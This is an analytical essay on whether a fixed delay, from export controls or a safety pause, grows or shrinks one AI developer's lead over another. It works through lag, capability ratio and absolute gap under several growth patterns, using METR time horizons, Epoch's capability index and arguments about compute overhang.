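# How a Fixed Delay in AI Development Changes the Lead Between Competitors

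## The claim, and three ways to measure a lead

Companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments can slow one side down in several ways. The United States restricts sales of advanced computer chips to China, which holds back Chinese developers. A law that requires safety tests before release, or a pause in development, would hold back American ones. People who argue about such measures often assume that a fixed delay today gives the other side a lead that keeps growing. Whether this happens depends on how AI progress works and on what one means by a lead.

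The leader is the developer or country with the more capable AI systems, and the follower is the one behind. A delay is a fixed stretch of calendar time during which something holds up all or part of one party's AI development. Much of the argument concerns compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. It also concerns algorithmic progress, which means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer reproduce part of a rival's ability without repeating the research behind it.

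Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets out a full case for delaying a rival in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It argues that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments and so find better methods. AI models also do a growing share of the research that produces the next generation of models. Anthropic concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which gives the side with more chips a lasting lead. It estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones today and hopes that tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the scenario it favours for 2028, that lead is still growing.

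Anthropic competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict. Compounding also would not account for all of the increase in the lead from several months to 12 or 24. Anthropic attributes how close the race is now to smuggled chips, data centres outside China and distillation, so closing those channels would lengthen the lead even if nothing compounded.

The reverse argument concerns a competitor that delays itself. In an early 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said opponents of AI legislation in the United States warn that "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us", and he called their argument "absolutely correct". But in the same answer he said a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be in front. This reasoning subtracts the delay from the lead, which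 leaves eighteen months.

The two remarks are compatible. If the parties are level, any delay puts the delayed one behind, even without compounding. Compounding is the further claim that the gap then keeps widening, or that six months of caution would use up more than six months of a two-year lead. The distinction matters for proposals to slow everyone, such as the voluntary industry-wide slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI supported the slowdown and President Trump opposed it.

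*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that summarises a report from the research organisation RAND, makes an even stronger version of the claim. It argues that if better AI speeds up AI progress, "a leader's advantage compounds exponentially". But the essay opens with a historical objection, that "History's commanding technological leads have always eroded." Britain lost its monopoly on machinery, and the United States its dominance in semiconductors, to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. The objection doesn't specify how quickly leads erode, so someone can accept the whole historical record and still want the chip controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

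### Lag, capability ratio and absolute gap

Two cyclists set out together along the same road, each riding at 15 kilometres an hour. A puncture delays one of them by 40 minutes. When the other has covered 30 kilometres, the delayed cyclist has covered 20.

Suppose two riders both travel at 15 kilometres an hour, and the leader has covered 30 kilometres when the follower has covered 20. If distance stands for capability, we can measure the lead in three ways. The lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which is 40 minutes. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's at the same moment, which is 30 over 20, or 1.5. The absolute gap is the leader's level minus the follower's, which is 10 kilometres. Three hours later, the riders have covered 75 and 65 kilometres. The lag is still 40 minutes and the gap is still 10 kilometres, but the ratio has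 dropped to about 1.15. It is therefore correct to say that the follower is catching up as measured by the ratio, and also that the lead hasn't changed as measured by the lag or the gap.

Let L(t) be the leader's level at time t and F(t) the follower's. The lag is the time τ for which F(t) = L(t − τ). The capability ratio is L(t)/F(t), and the absolute gap is L(t) − F(t).

Lag has the advantage of not depending on the scale. If every level is replaced by its logarithm or its square, the ratio and the gap change, but the date on which the leader stood where the follower stands now remains the same. The drawback is that lag measures the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, and a follower that moves more slowly than the leader did will need longer than that to reach the leader's present level. Lag also does not measure how much more the leader's systems can do, which is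 what a buyer or a defence ministry would want to know.

### Two measures of AI capability

AI progress has no standard unit, so the ratio and the gap between competitors depend on the measure used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks on which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure a model's time horizon. METR hires professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It uses estimates where it has no reliable human times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at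 which that chance is 50%. Models usually finish much sooner than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for far less than two hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the horizon, found that it had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. Growth has since sped up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

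The highest values are the least reliable. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR published an update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week.

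For comparing two developers, the growth rate of the time horizon matters more than its exact level, and it is also less sensitive to errors in the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor would change a gap stated in hours, but not a capability ratio or the lag. The test could not check whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could also be wrong.

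A more basic worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models manage much shorter tasks in practice and that their horizon at OpenAI has grown more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's own figures support his claim about task length. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that they succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours, not a week. In March the success rates were 23% and 13%, so progress was quick there too, although the mix of tasks that staff gave the agents may have changed since. If growth is slower on everyday research than on METR's tasks, a lead of a given number of months amounts to a smaller capability ratio in practice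 than METR's chart implies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single score built from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, as with temperature in degrees Celsius, so a lead can be measured as a lag or a gap in points, but not meaningfully as a ratio of scores.

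The best score on this index has risen roughly in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year and dates the change to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Growth may have sped up again since then. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The change is larger for Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased. According to figures that The Indian Express quotes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), scores on the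 company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's wider conclusions about the company, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

At 14 points a year, a follower that scores 7 points below the leader is six months behind. The index can barely resolve a gap that small. The table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is 6.9 points wide, or nearly six months of progress. Claims that one country is "several months" ahead describe leads of about that size.

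The same six-month lead looks larger on METR's scale. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, six months is one and two-thirds doublings, so the leader's time horizon is about 3.2 times the follower's. If the leader's models can handle a 40-hour task, the follower's can handle one of about 12.5 hours, an absolute gap of more than 27 hours. The same lead on the same day can therefore seem narrow as seven points on an index above 150 and large as a threefold advantage in time horizon.

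### What the compounding claim assumes

A delay of a few months becomes an ever larger lead only if capability keeps growing at a steady or rising percentage rate, on a scale that people have reason to care about. If growth levelled off, the follower could narrow the gap as the leader slowed.

The delay also has to set the developer back by its full length. The cyclist with the puncture would lose less than 40 minutes if she ate lunch while the glue dried and skipped the stop she had planned for later. A developer under a pause may or may not have equally useful work to do.

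Export controls restrict access to chips, so treating them as a delay requires the further assumption that more compute will keep producing more capability. Anthropic relies on this assumption when it writes that capability has risen with compute for more than a decade and that most past gains came from using more of it.

A follower in AI may gain from the leader's published methods or from distilling the leader's models. The compounding claim assumes that the follower gets no such help. Anthropic does not believe this is currently true, which is why, in its paper, it calls for action against distillation as well as tighter limits on chips.

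All of this could be true of two developers that improve at the same rate, with one some months behind the other. The strongest version of the claim is that being ahead makes the leader improve faster, because better AI systems do better AI research or earn the money for more chips. The leader's speed then depends on how far it has already progressed, and a delay makes the follower lose speed as well as time.

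## What a fixed delay does under different patterns of growth

Suppose two developers are at the same level and improving along the same path, and one then loses time τ. Once it resumes, it reaches every later level τ after its rival did, so F(t) = L(t − τ), where F(t) is the delayed developer's level at time t and L(t) is its rival's. This section assumes that the delay stays constant, though real followers may not stay the same number of months behind. The worked numbers that follow are calculated from this assumption and from chosen growth rates, and are not measurements or forecasts.

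The assumption fixes the lag at τ for any growth path, but the absolute gap and the capability ratio depend on the leader's recent progress. If τ is six months, the follower is now where the leader was six months ago. The absolute gap is therefore the amount the leader gained in those six months, and the capability ratio is the factor by which the leader's capability grew. The gap widens if the leader speeds up, but the ratio increases only if the leader's percentage growth rate rises.

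In Amodei's example, a country two years ahead spends six months on safety and keeps an 18-month lead. This subtraction is correct for the lag on any such path, but not for the ratio between the two countries' capabilities. If capability doubles every four months, a two-year lead is six doublings, or a ratio of 64, and an 18-month lead is four and a half doublings, or a ratio of about 23. The pause therefore reduces the lag by a quarter and the ratio by nearly two thirds.

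In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes the lag from what he calls catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. On a shared path the two are equal, since a follower six months behind needs six months to reach the point where the leader stopped. They differ when the follower's pace is not the same as the leader's.

### Five patterns of growth

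In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses an equation that produces most of the relevant growth patterns. In this equation, dL/dt = kL^r, the speed of progress equals a constant k times the current capability level L raised to a power r. The power r describes how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. If r is 0, capability has no effect on speed and growth is linear. If r is ½, doubling capability raises speed by about 41% and growth is quadratic. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles speed and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles speed and growth is faster than exponential.

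Under linear growth, the gap stays constant, as it does for the two cyclists. If the leader is at L = bt, the follower is at b(t − τ), and the gap is bτ. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is t/(t − τ). With a six-month delay, this ratio falls from 2 after one year to about 1.05 after ten.

Quadratic growth is a power law, L = t^n, with n = 2. After one year the leader is at 1 and a follower six months behind is at 0.25, so the ratio is 4 and the gap is 0.75. After ten years they are at 100 and 90.25, so the ratio has fallen to 1.11 while the gap has grown to 9.75. Whether the follower appears to be losing ground or to have nearly caught up therefore depends on which measure is used.

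With exponential growth at rate g, the leader's level is L = L₀e^(gt) and the follower's, delayed by τ, is F = L₀e^(g(t − τ)). The ratio L/F is e^(gτ), which stays constant because it doesn't depend on t. The gap L − F is a fixed share of L, so it grows as L grows.

A simple case of faster-than-exponential growth is L = 1/(T − t), which the equation gives when r = 2 and the units are chosen so that k = 1. T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower is at 1/(T − t + τ), so the ratio of leader to follower is (T − t + τ)/(T − t) = 1 + τ/(T − t). This ratio grows without limit as t approaches T.

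S-shaped growth starts out nearly exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling K. The standard version is the logistic curve, which adds a drag term to the exponential equation. The drag is negligible at first and cancels growth entirely when the level reaches K.

| Pattern | Leader's level L(t) | Lag | Capability ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | bt | τ | t/(t − τ), falls towards 1 | bτ, constant |
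| Power law, n above 1 | t^n | τ | (t/(t − τ))^n, falls towards 1 | about nτt^(n − 1), grows |
| Exponential | L₀e^(gt) | τ | e^(gτ), constant | (1 − e^(−gτ))L(t), grows at rate g |
| Faster than exponential | 1/(T − t) | τ | 1 + τ/(T − t), grows without limit | τ/((T − t)(T − t + τ)), grows without limit |
| S-shaped, midpoint m | K/(1 + e^(−g(t − m))) | τ | starts near e^(gτ), falls towards 1 | grows, peaks near the midpoint, then shrinks to zero |

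The lag is τ in every row of the table, but the lead can stay steady, grow or vanish. The claim that a delay turns into an ever larger lead holds in three rows if the lead is measured as an absolute gap, and in one row if it is measured as a ratio.

### The length of the delay and the time since

People who say that a delay has an "exponential" effect may be describing how the lead depends on the length of the delay or how the lead changes over time afterwards. Under exponential growth, these two relationships differ.

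If capability doubles every four months, a four-month delay produces a ratio of 2 between the competitors' capabilities, an eight-month delay a ratio of 4, and a one-year delay a ratio of 8. The ratio grows exponentially with the length of the delay, then stays constant once the delay is over. Similarly, if two savers each deposit £1,000 at 5% annual interest, one a year after the other, the early saver always has 5% more. The difference between their accounts is £50 when the second deposit is made and about £81 ten years later, because both accounts have grown.

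The lag and the log gap, which equals gτ, are both proportional to the delay. The absolute gap, as a share of the leader's level, is a half after a four-month delay, three quarters after eight months and seven eighths after a year. Each further month of delay adds less to this share because the gap cannot exceed the leader's level.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a low of four months and a high of 14. If capability on some measure doubled every four months throughout, American models would have been about 3.4, 2 and 11 times as capable as Chinese ones at those respective lags. The longest lag is three and a half times the shortest, but the ratio it implies is more than five times as large. A small error in an estimated lag can therefore become a large error in the estimate of how many times better the leader is.

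### Hours, index points and the choice of scale

If time horizons double every four months, a six-month delay puts the follower one and a half doublings behind, so the leader's horizon is 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.83, times the follower's. When the leader's horizon is 16 hours, the follower's is 5.7 hours and the gap is about 10 hours. A year later, both horizons have doubled three times, to 128 hours for the leader and 45 for the follower. The gap has grown to 83 hours, although the lag is still six months and the ratio is still 2.83.

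On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same six-month lead stays at 7.5 points as long as scores keep rising by 15 points a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the period since April 2024.

These results agree with each other. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 15 points a year is about three doublings a year, or one every four months, and 7.5 points is about one and a half doublings. The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons when analyzing whether progress has sped up, because this puts them on an approximately straight line.

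Chess has the same ambiguity. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so, as Ord points out, the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. He adds that AI progress can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another, often with no agreement on which scale is more natural.

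Hours are a familiar unit, but if a growing gap in hours meant a growing lead in ability, a developer that went from 16 to 128 hours in a year would have gained seven times as much ability in that year as in all the years before, because it added 112 hours to the earlier 16. Few people would say that about a year of steady progress on trend. By contrast, Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its index, but it warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score.

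The choice of measure depends on its purpose. The lag matters most to anyone who needs to know how much time they have. If the leader's newest model can find a class of software flaws and the follower's cannot yet, defenders have six months to repair them before the follower's models catch up, whether the difference is 10 hours or 83. A government that wants to know how long a safety test could delay its own developers before a rival catches up also needs the lag.

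The ratio is useful for contests decided by relative strength, such as chess, and for questions about shares. If one economy produces 2.83 times as much as another, it has about 74% of their combined output. This calculation works because outputs can be added. A time horizon 2.83 times as long can't be read as 2.83 times the revenue or military power, because no comparable rule converts one into the other.

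The absolute gap is useful when each unit is worth the same at every level, as with money. For time horizons, its importance depends on which jobs lie between the two levels. If an important job takes 12 hours, the leader at 16 hours has a decisive advantage over the follower at 5.7 hours. The advantage ends when the follower passes 12 hours, six months after the leader did. A later gap of 83 hours would not matter for that job, since both could do it.

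### When growth keeps speeding up

Under exponential growth, a fixed delay produces a lead that widens on the original scale but stays constant on a logarithmic scale. If L = 1/(T − t), the lead widens on both. With a constant half-year delay, the ratio of the leader's L to the follower's is 1.1 when the leader is five years from T, 1.5 when it is one year away, and 7 when it is one month away. The lead on the logarithmic scale is the natural logarithm of this ratio, which rises from about 0.1 to 0.4 and then 1.9.

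The two questions about "exponential" now have different answers. At any given date, the ratio rises linearly with the length of the delay. One month before T, each extra month of delay adds 1 to the ratio, so a six-month delay gives 7 and a twelve-month delay gives 13. For a fixed delay, however, the ratio grows without bound as the date approaches T.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this pattern to whole economies. It starts from ordinary exponential growth, under which an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times the size. It then supposes that AI can replace human labour, so that output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Each country follows Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is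 its starting output. This is the same curve as before, with T equal to 1/(kY₀), so a country that starts smaller has a later T. In this model the larger economy's share approaches 100%, even though the smaller one is always the same number of years behind.

Under this formula, a short lag produces an extreme share only very close to T. For one of two economies to hold 99% of their combined output, it must produce 99 times as much as the other. This happens less than two days before T with a lag of six months, and about five weeks before T with a lag of ten years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects such a model to hold all the way to T, so the numbers are least reliable in the last days before it.

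He also gives a reason to expect an earlier break. AI can improve AI only through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing, and each round takes time, which he calls the generation time. It may be seconds for the software wrapped around a model, months for the main training process and decades for a new way of making chips. If the generation time has a minimum, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while.

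In one of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and so on. The formula is e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and it has no date T. The ratio between the leader and a follower six months behind is e^(0.6t − 1.8), which is about 6 after six months and about 220 after twelve. The ratio grows exponentially, by 82% a month, and this is the pattern under which "a leader's advantage compounds exponentially" is literally true of the ratio. It requires both parties' percentage growth rates to keep rising every month.

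A one-time increase in the rate of progress has a much smaller effect. When progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, the gap between the leader and a follower with a constant six-month lag would have grown from 4 points to 7.5 over the next six months and then stopped growing.

The one-time effect can still be very large if the pace changes a lot. Suppose AI systems take over AI research at some level of capability and make it ten times faster, so that capability doubles about every 12 days instead of every four months. The leader reaches that level first and makes 15 doublings in the next six months, while the follower is still approaching it at the old pace. By the time the follower gets there, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's has risen from 2.83 to 32,768. The ratio then stays constant because both double at the same pace, and the lag is still six months.

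Gan models a transition of this kind on an index that runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and covers half of that distance in the last three. A follower six months behind trails by 0.058 at the start. If it stayed on the leader's path, Gan's equations imply that it would trail by about 0.71 when the leader finished, or twelve times as much. In Gan's model, however, the follower departs from that path because the leader's discoveries help it. Gan also takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data. As with Epoch's index, the zero is arbitrary, so a ratio of the leader's level to the follower's would be meaningless.

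Which of these calculations applies depends on whether AI progress keeps speeding itself up or changed pace only once.

### When growth runs into a ceiling

On the S-shaped curve, the gap grows at first and later disappears. With a ceiling of 100, an initial doubling time of four months, and a six-month delay, the follower is at about 0.36 when the leader is at 1, a ratio close to the 2.83 of pure exponential growth. When the leader is at 50, the follower is at 26. The gap peaks soon afterwards at about 25 points. When the leader reaches 90, the follower is at 76, and when the leader reaches 99, the follower is at 97. The gap closes because the leader slows as it nears the ceiling, so its most recent six months of progress add very little.

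Ord suggests that growth could hit a ceiling because, among other reasons, training data may lack the information some skills require, and even the best possible neural network may use its computing power far less effectively than is possible. He expects growth to speed up at first, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. The ratio between the leader and a follower on the same path would rise in the first phase, stay constant in the second and shrink in the third.

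A lead can therefore be both very large and short-lived. In the example of the tenfold speed-up, suppose capability can rise only about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, after AI takes over the research. At one doubling every 12 days, the leader reaches the limit in four months. The follower has not yet reached the takeover point by then, and the leader is about 1,450 times as capable. The follower reaches the takeover point after six months and draws level at the limit after ten.

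The outcome then depends on whether the leader can use those months to gain a lasting advantage. Forethought considers whether the leading country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing unclaimed resources, especially in space. It doubts that a modest lead would be enough, unless the first country to claim those resources could take far more than its share. In Gan's scenario, too, a temporary lead is decisive only if the leader can exploit it before either side completes the transition.

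A measure can also have a ceiling when the ability it measures does not. If the leader's model completes 99% of its tasks and the follower's completes 97.2%, the follower has nearly caught up in percentage terms. But the leader's model fails once in 100 tasks and the follower's about once in 36, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of almost 2.8 in tasks per failure. The difference hardly matters for a single question to a chatbot, but an agent that must complete 50 such tasks in a row, with independent chances of failure, succeeds about 61% of the time at the higher rate and 24% at the lower. Scores levelling off near a benchmark's maximum are therefore weak evidence that a lead has disappeared.

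### A single delay compared with slower growth

In the cases so far, the follower loses time once and then moves along the leader's path. A measure that permanently lowers the follower's growth rate has a different effect, though people often describe both this and a one-time delay as "slowing" a rival.

Suppose two competitors start level, and the leader's capability then multiplies by 8 every year while the follower's multiplies by 4. After t years the ratio between them is 8^t / 4^t = 2^t, so it doubles every year. The leader reached the follower's current level at time 2t/3, because 8^(2t/3) = 4^t, so the lag is t/3, or one third of the elapsed time. In general, if the leader's exponential growth rate is g and the follower's is h (the logarithms of their yearly multipliers), the lag after time t is t(1 − h/g).

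| Time since the start | Single six-month delay, both at 8x a year afterwards | No delay, follower at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | ratio 2.83, lag 6 months | ratio 2.83, lag 6 months |
| 3 years | ratio 2.83, lag 6 months | ratio 8, lag 1 year |
| 6 years | ratio 2.83, lag 6 months | ratio 64, lag 2 years |

The two cases give identical numbers at 18 months. An observer who compared the best models on that date could not tell which case had occurred without knowing how fast each side was moving. A temporary slowdown can also have the same effect as a delay. If the follower grew at two thirds of the normal rate for 18 months and then returned to the leader's growth rate, it would stay six months behind, just as if it had stopped completely for six months.

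In Gan's simplest model, both sides move at constant speeds. A leader that slows down indefinitely stays ahead only if it still moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, however large the initial lead, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. A temporary full stop can therefore be safer for the leader than a mild but permanent slowdown.

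The ratio between leader and follower can widen even when the follower is only delayed, not permanently slower. On the path 1/(T − t), a leader one year from T is growing at 100% a year, while a follower six months behind it is growing at 67%. The follower will reach 100% in six months, when it gets to where the leader is now. Comparing their growth rates at a single moment would make this delay look like a lasting handicap. Tracking the lag over time distinguishes the two, because the lag stays at six months if both are on the same accelerating path and lengthens if the follower is on a slower one.

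## Whether a pause costs as much progress as its length

If a developer stops for six months and everything that feeds its progress also stops, it restarts six months behind where it would have been. Real pauses rarely stop everything. A developer can halt its largest training runs while its staff continue studying existing models. It can halt research but keep buying chips and building data centres, so it restarts with more hardware than it had before. If it only delays a release, its capability keeps rising inside the company, but it loses revenue and experience with customers. A government could do the reverse and ban new data centres while research continues in existing ones.

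Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI systems, need not leave resources idle. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes moving compute and staff from the riskiest automated AI research to either serving customers or making further research safer. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today. A developer that followed it would lose some progress but would still have its chips, staff and income when the restriction ended.

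### When inputs keep growing during the pause

Suppose a developer's capability depends on its accumulated research effort, meaning all the chip time and working hours it has put into research. Suppose also that these inputs grow at rate n for reasons unrelated to the developer, as chip factories expand, more people train as engineers, and investors put more money into the industry. The developer pauses for τ years and then resumes with the inputs it would have had without the pause.

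Let t be the number of years since the pause ended, and let one unit of effort be defined so that a rival that never paused adds 1 unit a year at t = 0. At time t the rival adds e^(nt) units a year, and its total so far is e^(nt)/n. The paused developer missed the effort of the τ years before t = 0, which is M = (1 − e^(−nτ))/n. After the pause both add effort at the same rate, so M stays constant.

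The lag ℓ is the time since the rival's total equalled the paused developer's present total:

e^(n(t − ℓ))/n = e^(nt)/n − M

Multiplying by n, dividing by e^(nt) and taking logarithms gives

ℓ = −(1/n) ln(1 − nM e^(−nt))

As t grows, the term with M in it shrinks towards zero, and the lag shrinks with it.

If inputs triple every year, n is about 1.1. A developer that resumes after a six-month pause has 58% of its rival's accumulated effort and is six months behind. Over the next year, the rival's total triples while the missing amount stays the same, so the shortfall drops from 42% of the rival's total to 14% and the lag falls to about 1.7 months. After two years, the shortfall is 5% and the lag is half a month.

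Tripling each year is close to the recent growth in hardware. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the AI industry, puts the doubling time of the world's installed AI computing capacity at seven months, which is slightly more than a tripling each year. If inputs grew more slowly, the developer would take longer to catch up after the pause. If they only doubled each year, it would still be 2.7 months behind after one year, and if they didn't grow at all, it would stay six months behind for good.

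The absolute gap can keep growing even as the lag shrinks. In the earlier example of time horizons that double every four months, a leader at 16 hours was about 10 hours ahead. If the pause ends at that point, a year later the leader is at 128 hours and the paused developer, 1.7 months behind, is at 96. After two years they are at 1,024 and about 935 hours. The gap has grown from 10 hours to 32 and then 89, although the paused developer is now only about two weeks behind.

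The result holds whatever the returns to research (the capability gained from each extra unit of effort), provided that they are the same for both developers and that late effort is as good as early effort. Ord's generation time limits how far extra chips can make up for lost months, because one training run must finish before anyone can learn from it and plan the next. If the missed rounds of research matter more than the missed chip time, the lag shrinks more slowly than the formula implies.

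### When inputs come from the developer's own progress

Suppose instead that a developer pays for next year's chips with the revenue from this year's models, and that those models do much of its research. Its inputs then depend on the progress it has already made. If E is its accumulated effort, then dE/dt = f(E), where f is whatever rule turns past progress into new inputs.

E does not change during the pause, so f(E) does not either. The developer resumes with the same level and inputs it had when it stopped, and repeats its rival's path six months late, so the lag stays at six months whatever f is. This is the case in which the earlier results for a shared path apply.

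A one-year pause sets a developer back a full year only if nothing outside the developer improves its position while it waits. Chips can't get cheaper, and outside researchers can't publish anything it could use. Its revenue can't grow either, even if it keeps selling its existing models. A developer that stops training but keeps selling is somewhere between a complete standstill and normal development.

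### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is hardware that developers could use to train more capable models but are not using that way. If research stops while developers keep buying chips, an overhang builds up. When the pause ends, a developer can run a far larger training job than its last one, and capability jumps.

Some people worried about AI safety argue that a pause could backfire by making later progress faster. The 2023 post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models this argument. It expresses capability as the sum of the logarithms of spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. In the model, once this sum reaches a fixed level, AI can do most intellectual work and a "takeoff" begins. If a pause mainly holds back software, the world reaches that level with more hardware and more software improvements still to find. AIs doing research on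 that hardware then find those improvements quickly.

The post illustrates this with faster spending, which it treats as having a similar effect to a pause in software. When developers use up the room for more spending three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Most of that increase depends on the assumption that a bigger training cluster can run more AI researchers as soon as training ends, an effect the post says the model may greatly overestimate. Without that assumption, the peak speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. The post also describes some of the parameters as arbitrary. The model therefore gives a reason to think the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The model also assumes that the room for more spending is fixed, but a reader objected that it doubles every couple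 of years as the world buys more AI chips. If so, a pause would leave more of it unused.

The overhang argument is about how dangerous it would be to resume development after a pause, but it also affects who would be ahead in a contest between two developers. The jump in capabilities that makes a pause more dangerous also lets the paused developer catch up, so it is hard to argue both that a pause would create a large overhang and that the paused developer would permanently lose its lead.

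*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives a reason to doubt that much hardware would sit idle. Demand for AI has grown faster than the supply of chips, and rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, have begun to rise sharply. If a developer stopped training, its customers would use the chips. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute, only weeks after it had paused some of its training.

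But a chip shortage doesn't rule out a jump when a pause ends. A developer can take chips back from its customers when it resumes training, though it loses revenue. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said recent gains had come mostly from older clusters, and that far more compute was under construction or about to come online. A pause that ended just after a large data centre opened would allow a jump even if every older chip had been in use throughout.

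### When a pause costs more than its length

Both derivations assume that the developer keeps its place in the market. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes the success of OpenAI and Anthropic partly to a feedback loop in which early success attracts investment, customers and skilled staff, which bring more success. It estimates that a lag of about eight months is enough to make an AI product uncompetitive. A long pause could break the loop, and the developer would resume with fewer inputs than it had before.

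Suppose the developer that paused resumes with a share s of its rival's inputs and never recovers the rest. Its accumulated effort then approaches the same share s of the rival's total, and its lag approaches −(1/n) ln s, where n is the growth rate of inputs. The table shows the lag in months after a six-month pause if inputs triple every year.

| Inputs on resuming, as a share of the rival's | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
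|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 58% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 6 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

In six months of growth at this rate, a rival's inputs rise by 73%. A developer that pauses for those six months and resumes with the same inputs has 58% of its rival's and stays six months behind. The gap is smaller if the developer's inputs grew during the pause and larger if they shrank.

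A paused developer's inputs could shrink because a rival can take over what it gives up. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, couldn't use its Colossus 1 data centre and is handing it to Anthropic, according to the same essay. Developers also have to queue for new capacity. The essay cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's production of memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027, so a developer that cancelled its orders might wait a long time for new ones.

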